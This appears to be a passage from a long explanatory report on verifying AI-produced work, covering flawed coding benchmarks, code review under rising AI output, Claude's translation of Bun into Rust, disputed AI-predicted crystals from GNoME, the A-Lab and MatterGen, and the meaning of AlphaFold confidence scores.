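OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the collection. Experienced engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. This time the reviewers also looked for lenient tests, which let incomplete code pass. The two groups disagreed most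 about this flaw, which was the engineers' most common label on 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile reached 80.3%, which means the model failed about 144 tasks. Even if all of those were among the 200 tasks that the agents and the researcher judged broken, the model passed at least 56 broken tasks. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes. A model can also guess an unstated requirement or have memorized it. In its February audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned a setting that is not clearly required by the description but appears in the project's published release notes. OpenAI found less evidence of memorization in SWE-bench Pro.

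### Whether maintainers would accept the code

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge into its main code. Their judgement is a stricter check than the tests, but it is still a proxy for how the code will perform in use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models, including 265 that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. They did not know whether a person or an AI system had written a fix.

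The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. Maintainers evidently disagree with each other, or with their predecessors, about what is good enough. METR adjusted for this by treating 68% as a perfect score, and still found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

Many rejections concerned style or the project's conventions, which a model could probably fix after a round of comments. The models in METR's study had only one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise their work. Other rejections were for fixes that didn't solve the reported problem or that broke other code, which the tests are supposed to catch. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks during the review, so some of these verdicts may be mistaken. The newest model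 in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

Tests seemed to make the opposite error, rejecting correct fixes, less often. METR gave the maintainers 31 fixes from 27 tasks that had failed the tests, and they found a wrongly rejected fix in only one task. This is compatible with OpenAI's 16.4%, because an overly strict test causes no error until someone submits a correct fix, and 27 tasks are a small sample. The tasks were also small, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study of 18 harder tasks. Changes of that size take much longer to review and contain more problems that tests could miss.

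### Code review when output rises

Companies also ask programmers to review each other's pull requests, which are proposed sets of edits. The reviewer comments on the pull request, approves it or asks for changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The developers met the goal in the tenth month, and by then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

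The number of pull requests had more than tripled since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half:

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewers (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

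The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed pull requests because the total also grew. If the percentages start from the same period as the volume figures, then 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review in early 2025. By April 2026, each 100 had grown to 310, of which 99 had no human review, nine times as many as before. People were also reviewing more than twice as many pull requests, though they often approved them without comment.

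The company merged these changes, so they did not pile up in a visible queue. Verification debt began to build up as soon as other programmers relied on them.

There was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have been good substitutes, many human reviews may never have caught much, or the defects may not have surfaced yet. As He and colleagues point out, their measures miss outages, security problems and code that becomes harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which gave its developers AI tools with no spending limit.

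Reviewing AI-written code may take longer. Comparing pull requests by the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, He and colleagues found that AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. AI review doesn't obviously solve the problem either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combines a survey with interviews of 24 developers who review a lot of code, reports that developers found AI review helpful for quality and speed, but that those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up. Perhaps the most overloaded teams are the most likely to adopt it, which would hide a real benefit. Some companies have stopped trying to keep up. The software company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

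Much of the extra code may never reach users. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Review could be one obstacle to releasing code, along with deciding what is worth building and getting anyone to use it.

### Rewriting Bun

The strongest case for trusting tests comes from a program that already had a working version. Bun runs JavaScript programs and has more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate all of Bun, about 535,000 lines, from the programming language Zig into Rust. He wanted Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

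Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, and the translation took 11 days. At Anthropic's public prices it would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

Nobody could read a million new lines in 11 days, so Sumner relied on tests and AI reviewers. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run on the new version without translation. On one Linux system they made about 1.39 million comparisons. At least two other copies of Claude checked each piece of code for mistakes, seeing only the changes and not the reasoning of the copy that wrote them. Sumner monitored these reviews and compared much of the old and new code himself. He merged the translation on 14 May, once the whole suite passed on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted.

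The tests could show that the new Bun behaved as expected in a very large number of cases. People had written them over several years for the old version, and when the tests didn't settle a question, the developers could run the old version to see what it did. Most AI-written programs lack these advantages. For a new program, someone has to decide what the right answers are, and often the same AI system writes both the code and the tests.

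By July Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Many came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that updated Bun's records sat inside a debugging check. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive, so the fault didn't appear in the developers' debugging version.

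Another fault came from a placeholder number that Claude had left in the code, which reduced the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit. The fault also exposed an old counting error that Claude had copied from the Zig version. A test suite that requires the new program to behave like the old one can't catch mistakes they share. Despite the million or so comparisons, the last Zig version had at least 128 bugs that the new version fixes.

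Other kinds of checks found more problems. Two days after the merge, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarised a public bug report about a function that could leave the program pointing to memory it no longer owned, in code that Rust treats as safe. The team has since run 11 rounds of AI security review. It also uses fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review before merging.

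The new version has mostly worked well in real-world use. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on it since June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. Prisma, a company that tested Bun for its cloud service, found the new version more reliable than the old one under the conditions it tested, but warned that people still needed to review the translated code. Bun 1.4, the first stable release in Rust, came out in August. Sumner's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) announced fixes for 202 more issues on 4 September, but that total doesn't distinguish new faults from old ones.

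The tests also didn't show how easily people can maintain the new code. A commenter in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a forum discussion among Zig programmers, argued that the quoted cost is too low because Bun still has to pay to get the code into normal Rust style, which a traditional rewrite would have included. Sumner plans to restructure the code gradually, but he sees its similarity to the old version as an advantage because it makes the code familiar to his team.

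### The cost of a proof

A formal proof can cover every possible input, but for most of the history of programming only a few projects had the resources to produce one. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code met a formal specification. The proof took about 11 person-years, or about 20 including the tools they had to build first, whereas designing and writing the code had taken little more than two. They had to assume that the hardware and the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, worked correctly.

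At 11 person-years for the seL4 proof, one person could verify about 800 lines of code a year. The Rust version of Bun has about 780,000 lines, so a proof at that rate would take nearly 1,000 person-years. The actual effort could be higher, because the parts of a large program interact in more ways and because the seL4 team designed its code to be easy to verify.

AI has probably made this estimate obsolete. Claude's eleven-day formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem is about 70 times as long as the seL4 proof, which has about 200,000 lines. Lines in the two proofs are not equivalent, but a few specialists are clearly no longer the only ones who can write long formal proofs. Programs with proofs are already in use, including two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann hypothesis proof.

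The specification is harder to automate. Keles observes that a perfect prover doesn't supply good theorems about a system, and that an AI system translating a vague request into a formal one has to guess what the person meant. A large part of Bun's goal is to behave like Node.js, an older program that does the same job. Bun's developers measure progress by running tests from Node.js, and version 1.4 added 1,517 of them. To prove Bun correct, someone would first have to state all of that behaviour exactly and decide which of Node.js's quirks to keep.

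### Vulnerability reports

Outsiders often report the flaws that tests miss. Someone has to check each report of a security flaw, and in open-source projects that person is often a volunteer. They have to reproduce the problem, decide whether an attacker could exploit it, and write a fix if so. AI lets people produce plausible reports in minutes, including reports of flaws that don't exist.

From 2019, the curl project paid rewards for confirmed security flaws in its data-transfer program, which is built into a vast number of devices. It spent more than $100,000 on 87 flaws. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, ended the rewards in January 2026. According to his announcement, more than 15% of reports had once turned out to be real, but the share fell below 5% in 2025. Volunteers who used to read six or seven reports to find one real flaw now had to read more than twenty, so finding each flaw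 took about three times as long even if the time needed to read a report hadn't changed.

Ending the rewards reduces the number of reports but doesn't make any of them easier to check, and it removes one reason for skilled researchers to look for flaws in curl. In Bun's fuzzing, by contrast, Claude has to reproduce each failure and propose a fix before a person sees it. A false alarm about a crash is unlikely to get that far. Reproducing the failure doesn't show that the fix is right, so a person still has to review each fix.

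## Materials: predicted crystals and the laboratories that make them

Public databases now hold millions of hypothetical crystals. Robots have begun to make a few of them, and chemists have disputed what the robots made.

### Stability on paper

A prediction specifies which elements a crystal contains, in what proportions, and where each atom sits in the unit cell, a small block that repeats in every direction. Researchers then compute the energy of that arrangement, usually with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method for calculating how electrons behave in a material. To count as stable, the crystal must have no more energy than any mixture of other substances that the same atoms could form.

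Suppose that elements A and B form one known compound, AB, and that forming it releases 400 millielectronvolts (meV) of energy per atom. Someone now proposes a compound A₃B. Its four atoms could instead form one unit of AB, with two atoms of A left over. Forming that mixture releases 2 × 400 = 800 meV, or 200 meV for each of the four atoms. If forming A₃B releases only 150 meV per atom, its energy is 50 meV per atom higher than the mixture's, and it should tend to break up. If forming it releases 230 meV per atom, it is stable.

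On a graph of energy against composition, the lowest energies that any substance or mixture can reach form a line called the convex hull. Stable compounds lie on the line, and any other compound's distance above it measures how unstable that compound is. Each newly found stable compound lowers the line and can leave others above it, so that they no longer count as stable. For example, forming a compound A₂B from its elements releases 275 meV per atom, which makes it more stable than a mixture of A and AB, which releases 267. If A₃B is then found to release 230, A₂B no longer counts as stable, because a mixture of A₃B and AB releases 287.

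Energy above the hull is a proxy check, and small errors can change the result. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 compounds that appear in more than one database. Fourteen were below the hull of the other compounds in one database and above it in another. Machine-learning models that estimate energies faster than DFT have a similar problem. According to Materials Project's *Matbench Discovery*, a public benchmark, even accurate models can wrongly label many compounds as stable, because most candidates lie close to the hull.

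The calculation also describes the crystal at absolute zero, while chemists make most crystals in a furnace. At high temperature, a different arrangement may be more stable, or the atoms may form another compound and remain in it.

The databases also give every element its own positions in the unit cell, but in many real crystals two elements share a set of positions at random. About half of the entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of crystals people have made, have this kind of disorder. A predicted crystal may therefore be an ordered version of something chemists have known for decades in its disordered form.

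### Making a crystal and identifying it

The decisive check is to make the compound and determine its structure. Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida used arc melting, partly because it is inexpensive. In this method, an electric arc melts the elements together under argon gas. The researchers melted each sample three to five times, for 15 to 30 seconds each time, then kept some samples at 1,000 °C for a week to let the atoms rearrange.

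Chemists usually make oxides by mixing powders and heating them, often with repeated grinding and firing. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe a shorter version of this process used by the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. At the heating rates they give, a batch heated to 1,000 °C spends about seven hours in the furnace before it starts to cool. A single attempt takes less time and money than a drug trial, but a new compound may need many attempts. Merchant and Cubuk (2023) write in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* that a new stable crystal can take months of experiments.

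To identify the product, a chemist grinds it to powder and measures how it scatters X-rays. Regularly spaced atoms scatter X-rays strongly only at certain angles, so the measurement gives a graph with peaks at those angles. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the unit cell, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. The A-Lab takes eight minutes to scan a sample.

The chemist then interprets the graph by Rietveld refinement. Software computes the peaks a proposed structure would produce and adjusts the structure until they match the measurement as closely as possible. But a good match doesn't prove the structure is right, because several structures can produce the same peaks (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*). A chemist who claims a new material therefore also has to rule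 out known compounds and leftover ingredients.

Disorder can be especially hard to detect. An ordered crystal usually produces a few extra peaks, but these are faint if the elements have similar numbers of electrons. The Florida group made a sample with the composition Al₄FeCo₃ and could not tell whether its iron and cobalt atoms were in the predicted order. Iron and cobalt differ by one electron, so the extra peaks would have been at most 0.04% as high as the tallest one.

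### GNoME's 381,000 stable crystals

The largest set of predictions came from Google DeepMind. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, trained neural networks called GNoME to estimate a crystal's energy from its structure or composition. They started with about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, an open database of computed crystals. They then altered known crystals to produce more than a billion candidates, used the networks to select promising ones, and trained the networks further on DFT calculations for those. After six rounds, more than 80% of the selected structures were stable according to DFT, up from less than 6% at the start.

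Merchant and colleagues found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to earlier databases. Many of these competed with each other, so only 381,000 remained on the hull after the team added the new structures. The additions also pushed at least 5,000 supposedly stable materials off the hull, and later discoveries could displace GNoME's structures too.

Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, which shows that some of GNoME's predictions correspond to real crystals. Those 736 are 0.2% of the 381,000, but that isn't a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the rest. Merchant and colleagues also repeated part of the work with a more accurate form of DFT, and 84% of the new compounds of two or three elements remained stable. This check can catch some errors in the energies, but it doesn't address disorder.

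Merchant and colleagues called their work an order-of-magnitude expansion in the stable materials known to humanity. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri disagreed in 2024. According to the review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), they found little evidence that the candidates were new, credible and useful all at once. A stable compound may have no use, and computing an ordered version of a known compound doesn't make it new. Leeman and colleagues looked at a small part of the GNoME collection and noticed the latter problem there too.

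Nobody seems to have published an update to the count of 736 GNoME crystals that people have made. Aykol (2024), one of GNoME's developers, still gave that figure in a presentation almost a year after GNoME's release, and cited one group that had used the database to make new materials. A later review, *From prediction to realization*, describes a gap between the millions of predicted structures and the several hundred that existed when the predictions came out.

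### A test of 34 predictions

The Florida group provided better evidence on such predictions by trying to make 34 compounds from three other databases. Each compound contained three elements and lay on or near the hull.

| What formed | Compounds |
|---|---|
| A structure that at least one database put lowest and below the hull | 6 |
| A different ordered structure with slightly higher energy | 2 |
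| A disordered crystal | 11 |
| A mixture of other substances | 11 |
| Something the group could not identify | 4 |

Other researchers had already reported three of the eight successes. Only three of the eight, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, had both the predicted kind of order and a composition nobody had reported. The remaining two were partly new. One had a known structure at a new composition, and the other had a known composition whose structure nobody had determined. Three of the disordered crystals, including Al₄FeCo₃, could also have the predicted structures, so the count of eight may be slightly too low.

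Choosing more carefully which predictions to test might help a lot. Di Gianluca and colleagues looked for compounds that were below the hull in one of the databases, had a low estimated risk of disorder, and would not spontaneously distort when their atoms vibrated. Of the 34 compounds, 11 met all three conditions, and eight of those formed, while none of the other 23 did. But they derived this rule from the same 34 results, so it may work less well on new compounds.

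Earlier tests gave very different results depending on how chemists chose the targets. Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a single, well-understood chemical family. Narayan and colleagues tried to make 15 sulfides and selenides in systems with no known three-element compounds, and none formed. A single success rate for predicted crystals would therefore mean little, and nobody can apply the Florida group's rate to GNoME's list.

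### The A-Lab's 17 days

The A-Lab's developers wanted to close the gap between prediction and synthesis by automating the laboratory. They selected targets from the Materials Project and compared them with DeepMind's data. The robots mixed powders, loaded up to eight samples into each of four furnaces, and scanned the products. In November 2023 the team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days.

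The A-Lab used software to evaluate each sample. For every target, the team trained a neural network on simulated X-ray patterns, with 200 variations for each known or predicted compound to imitate the imperfections of real samples. A hundred versions of the network then predicted which compounds the sample contained, and the share that agreed served as a confidence score. A second program used Rietveld refinement to estimate how much of each compound was present. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the A-Lab stopped working on that target. Otherwise it chose another recipe, using the reactions it had already observed to avoid recipes unlikely to work.

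Leeman and colleagues reanalysed the results and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They examined 36 samples that they classed as full successes by the A-Lab team's standard, two of which had needed human help, and found at least one serious problem with 35. For 24 samples, they found no evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known. For 18, the computed peaks matched the measured ones too poorly to support any conclusion. The A-Lab team had refined eight samples using a structure other than the predicted one, and three compounds were already in the ICSD.

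One of the disputed compounds was Mg₃NiO₄. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the unit cell shrinks steadily as the share of nickel rises. The predicted crystal would have magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which would produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern has no such peak, and the unit cell is the size expected for a random mixture with three magnesium atoms per nickel atom. The sample therefore had the intended composition but was probably a mixture of a kind chemists had studied for years. Five other samples appeared to be related to Naples yellow, a pigment known to the ancient Egyptians.

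For this reanalysis, Leeman and colleagues recovered the data from published graphs and did not know the instrument's exact settings. They did not claim that their own fits were definitive.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team responded in 2026 with a formal *Author Correction*, explaining that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because the training data had included it, which left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. After refining the X-ray patterns again by hand, they confirmed 36 and called the other four inconclusive. Outside reviewers assessed this new analysis. The team also changed "novel materials" to "inorganic materials" in the paper's original title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

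### Faster synthesis and slower judgement

The correction did not fully settle the dispute, because the two groups define success differently. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues consider it a different material, and usually a known one. Both groups can therefore be right about the same sample. But they also disagree about the fits. Szymanski and colleagues say they can explain each of the 36 patterns satisfactorily only if the target is present, while Leeman and colleagues found that known compounds explained many of them better.

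The robots sped up synthesis, testing 353 recipes in 17 days, but a corrected account of the products took more than two years to appear. Much of that time presumably went into correspondence and peer review. Still, seven chemists needed up to two months to write their reanalysis, and the experts disagreed even after that.

The weak judgement came only partly from the software. People on the A-Lab team also checked the patterns and substituted disordered structures when the predicted ones fitted badly. They made the final Mg₃NiO₄ sample themselves, by regrinding and reheating what the robots had produced. Even with better software, the team would still have had to decide what to call new.

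Only 30% of the A-Lab's recipes produced their targets, and its robots failed to make 17 targets. In 11 of those cases the reactions were too slow, and the lab's planning software could not schedule longer heating or regrinding. The team reported making two of the 17, including Mg₃NiO₄, after people did this by hand.

By 2026 the tools for judging samples had improved. The Florida group's search program compared each pattern with known structures, predicted structures and a disordered version of every ordered one, which addresses the most common error that Leeman and colleagues found. Claude ran refinements and searched the literature, while the researchers made the final decisions. The researchers still could not identify what had formed in four samples, and could not determine the order in three others, where the X-ray measurement didn't contain enough information. Better software would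 not help with those three, so someone would need to use another technique.

Checking whether a compound is new can also go wrong before lab work begins. The Florida group found in a later, more thorough literature search that others had already made three of its successful compounds. One of them, YSnCu, was in the ICSD, although the Materials Project had labelled it theoretical. A better search at the start would have taken far less work than making the three compounds.

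### MatterGen's one compound

In 2025 Zeni and colleagues at Microsoft presented MatterGen, an AI model that generates crystal structures with properties a user asks for. To demonstrate it, they made one of the materials it generated, TaCr₂O₆, a very hard oxide of tantalum and chromium. The sample turned out to be disordered, with the two metals sharing the same positions.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that this material was already known. In 1971, chemists reported a disordered tantalum chromium oxide with equal amounts of the two metals, and MatterGen's reference data included it. The published structures look different at first, but rotating one by 90 degrees makes them match within measurement error.

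The proportions of the metals are also in dispute. Zeni and colleagues reported two chromium atoms for every tantalum atom. Their refinement set the thermal motion of the atoms to zero, which is physically impossible and can distort the estimated proportions. When Juelsholt corrected this and refitted the data, the estimate fell to about 1.3, closer to the 1971 material. Juelsholt warns that this estimate could also be wrong, because Zeni and colleagues did not describe their instrument in enough detail, and suggests measuring the sample again.

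Nobody had reported the exact composition that MatterGen proposed, but chemists can vary the proportions in such a mixture continuously, so counting every unreported composition as new would make the number of new materials practically unlimited. A new mixture could be worthwhile if it performed better, but the older one resists compression more strongly, at 181 gigapascals compared with 169. Juelsholt found no other known compounds among MatterGen's published proposals, except some iron oxides that Zeni and colleagues had flagged as probably disordered. One disputed sample is weak evidence about how many of those proposals chemists could make.

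### Newer laboratories and the length of the list

Several companies now want to run autonomous laboratories on a larger scale. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that Radical AI, a New York company, can make and measure more than 25 alloys a day. That figure includes all samples, whether or not they are new. The company's chief science officer, Gerbrand Ceder, helped lead the A-Lab project.

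Laboratories that search for better properties avoid some of the A-Lab's problems. According to Chip.pl's *Naukowcy mają sześć nowych stopów do druku 3D. Wymyślił im je komputer* (2026), an autonomous laboratory developed by Yu Zou's team found six promising new alloys of nickel, cobalt and chromium within a few weeks. One kept its hardness at high temperature about 4.5% better than a common commercial alloy. The team could measure hardness directly, and didn't need to prove that the atoms had a particular order, because metals in such alloys usually share positions at random.

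Rainbow, a system with four robotic modules, carried out 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals, adjusting the process to improve their brightness and colour purity (*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*). The experiments were numerous, but they aimed to improve a known family of materials. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) warns that autonomous work is still hard to scale up when a material needs high temperatures or several processing steps, as many of the predicted crystals do.

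At these rates, working through all 381,000 GNoME predictions would take a single laboratory decades or centuries:

| Assumed rate | Predictions tested per day | Time for the list |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab's 57 targets in 17 days | 3.4 | 311 years |
| 25 samples a day, one recipe per prediction | 25 | 42 years |
| 25 samples a day, as many recipes per prediction as the A-Lab needed | 4 | 258 years |

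The second row is too optimistic for most compounds, since the A-Lab tried an average of about six recipes per target. A hundred laboratories like the A-Lab could finish in roughly three years, but they would also produce about 2,000 X-ray patterns a day for someone to judge. Meanwhile, the list would keep growing. In *Material Discovery Bench*, a test of AI models by the company Discovered Materials, all seven models found new materials that calculations predicted to be stable, but only one of the proposed materials had a plausible synthesis route.

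In practice, nobody needs to check the whole list. Merchant and colleagues picked out 528 GNoME crystals that might conduct lithium ions well enough for use in batteries. If these were no harder to make than the A-Lab's earlier targets, the lab could attempt all of them in about five months. The other predictions can go unchecked until someone wants to build on them.

Some researchers already use unchecked predictions. They search the databases for possible superconductors and magnets, and experimental groups then spend time trying to make the best candidates. AI developers also train new models on the databases, so the models can reproduce mistakes in the data. Juelsholt found a mistake in the Materials Project, which is part of MatterGen's training data. An entry labelled as experimentally verified gives a tantalum chromium oxide a structure that it doesn't have at that composition.

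## Protein structures: 200 million predictions and few experiments

Biologists have an even larger stock of predictions than materials scientists, and they use it every day. The AlphaFold database contains about 241 million predicted protein structures, while experimentalists have determined roughly 250,000. Nobody can check the predictions one by one, so biologists rely on a two-yearly blind test of the prediction methods and on a confidence score for each part of each prediction.

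### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that usually folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein can do, such as which other molecules it can bind. Reading the order of the residues from a gene is easy, but finding the shape is hard. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from this order. It was trained on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive. It also uses related proteins from other species, because two residues that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein.

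The AlphaFold database began with 360,000 predictions for 21 organisms and grew to 214 million in 2022, according to *AlphaFold two years on* (2024). EMBL-EBI, the European institute that runs the database with DeepMind, gives the current total as 241,070,489 in its *AlphaFold Database release notes*. The PDB had 251,217 entries in early 2026, according to RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*, so there are about 960 predictions for every experimental structure. Many proteins appear in the PDB more than once, so the gap in coverage is even wider.

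Predictions can also leave the database without being checked by experiment. Between the last two major versions, EMBL-EBI removed 39 million of them because the protein sequence catalogue that the database follows had retired the corresponding entries.

### The cost of one experimental structure

In X-ray crystallography, researchers make and purify a protein, grow a crystal of it, and measure how the crystal scatters X-rays. Software turns the measurements into a map of the protein's electron density, and the researchers fit a model of the atoms into the map. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), they freeze the protein in a thin layer of ice, photograph many copies of it, and combine the pictures into a similar map. *A cost-effective 200 kV cryo-EM core facility* (Gauvin, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) reports a map of one enzyme from gut bacteria made from more than two million particle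 images.

Collecting the data takes little time. *High-resolution cryo-EM using a common LaB6 120-keV electron microscope* reports that a typical data set takes 12 to 24 hours. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Structural Biology FY26 Price Sheet* (2025) lists a day of data collection at about $1,600 to $1,900, and purifying a protein costs about the same. But RCSB PDB's *Impact* assumes an average cost of $100,000 per structure, and Scientific American describes experiments that can take months or years.

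Labour and failed attempts presumably explain most of the difference. Attempts to crystallize one of the proteins that Gauvin and colleagues studied had failed. *An integrated workflow for structural virology with a 100 keV electron microscope* identifies sample preparation and long waits for microscopes as bottlenecks. The wait at Gauvin's facility in Montana is two weeks at most, but equipping the facility cost $3.46 million, excluding room renovations.

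Experimentalists released 17,629 structures in 2025. At that rate, they would need almost 14,000 years to determine as many structures as the AlphaFold database contains, and at $100,000 each the work would cost about $24 trillion.

### Blind tests

The blind test, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), has taken place every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have determined but not yet released, so no competitor can have trained a model on them. The organisers give competitors the proteins' sequences, and independent assessors compare the competitors' predictions with the experimental structures.

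AlphaFold 2 greatly improved the results in 2020, when the best prediction for a typical single protein scored above 90 out of 100 for how well the main chain matched the experiment. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that scores for single proteins barely improved between 2022 and 2024. They think most predictions now agree with experiments about as closely as experimental error allows. In 2024, the assessors also suggested possible improvements to three of the experimental structures.

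CASP tests prediction methods on a small, non-random sample of proteins. Its first sixteen rounds used about 1,300 targets, according to RCSB PDB, and each was a structure that some laboratory had managed to determine. Proteins that are hard to crystallize or freeze are therefore probably underrepresented. A biologist also can't determine from a method's good CASP result whether its prediction for a particular protein is right.

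### What a confidence score means

AlphaFold gives every residue a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the residue's predicted surroundings would match an experimental structure. The underlying measure, LDDT, is based on the distances from the residue to others within 15 ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and two bonded carbon atoms are typically about 1.5 Å apart. The share of these distances that the prediction matches is calculated at four tolerances, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and LDDT is the average of the four shares.

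Suppose a residue has 20 neighbours, and the prediction gets 14 of the distances right to within 0.5 Å, 17 to within 1 Å, 19 to within 2 Å and all 20 to within 4 Å. The residue's LDDT is the average of 70%, 85%, 95% and 100%, or 87.5. Calculating this requires an experimental structure, which most proteins don't have. AlphaFold's developers therefore used proteins with known structures to train part of the network to estimate the LDDT. This estimate is called the predicted LDDT, or pLDDT.

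Because the score covers only nearby residues, two halves of a protein can both score above 90 even if AlphaFold has placed them at the wrong angle to each other. AlphaFold provides a separate estimate of that kind of error.

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested what the scores mean in practice. They went back to the X-ray data for 215 recent structures and computed new electron density maps without using the PDB models. Earlier comparisons had mostly relied on those models, which can be wrong where the data are unclear. Most of the new comparisons used the 102 best maps. The team used AlphaFold predictions to help compute the maps, so any remaining bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

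Even so, the average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the PDB models. For comparison, the team also measured how much the same protein differs between two kinds of crystal:

| Confidence score | Median error | Share of residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
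| Same protein in two kinds of crystal | 0.3 Å | 5% |

For these proteins, one in ten residues with a score above 90 was out of position by more than 2 Å. The scores could still be well calibrated, because the errors in the table come from aligning whole proteins, so a residue can be in the right place relative to its neighbours and still be far off because a whole section has shifted. In DeepMind's own tests, the scores were as likely to be too low as too high, and their correlation with the true LDDT was 0.76.

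Side chains, the parts of residues that stick out from the main chain, often matter most for a protein's chemistry. Among residues that scored at least 70, about 20% of the predicted side chains differed substantially from the PDB model, and 7% clearly contradicted the map. The corresponding figures for two crystals of the same protein were 6% and 2%. Predictions were no better for the residues that biologists care about most. Of 733 residues mentioned in papers about these structures, 53, or 7%, had side chains that contradicted the data.

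The proteins in the study were unusually easy for AlphaFold, with 86% of residues having confidence scores above 90. Only 36% of residues in human proteins score that high. A typical prediction for a human protein is therefore less reliable, though users can see this from its lower scores.

### Questions the scores don't answer

The predictions that Terwilliger and colleagues tested leave out drugs, metal ions and other molecules that might bind to the protein and change its shape, so a high score doesn't show that the predicted shape is right when such a molecule is bound. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can include these molecules. For CASP's 2024 round, two drug companies provided 228 structures of drug-like molecules bound to four proteins. AlphaFold 3 placed the molecules better than any of the competing groups, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that such methods often fell short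 of experimental accuracy. The test was also relatively easy, because the PDB already contained similar structures.

Almost every one of these molecules had an accurate prediction from at least one group, but most methods also produced many poor ones. A chemist therefore needs to know which prediction to believe. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment*, the announcement of the 2026 round, calls a model without reliable accuracy estimates "of very limited value". In that round, CASP asks competitors for the first time to estimate their own accuracy for proteins with bound molecules.

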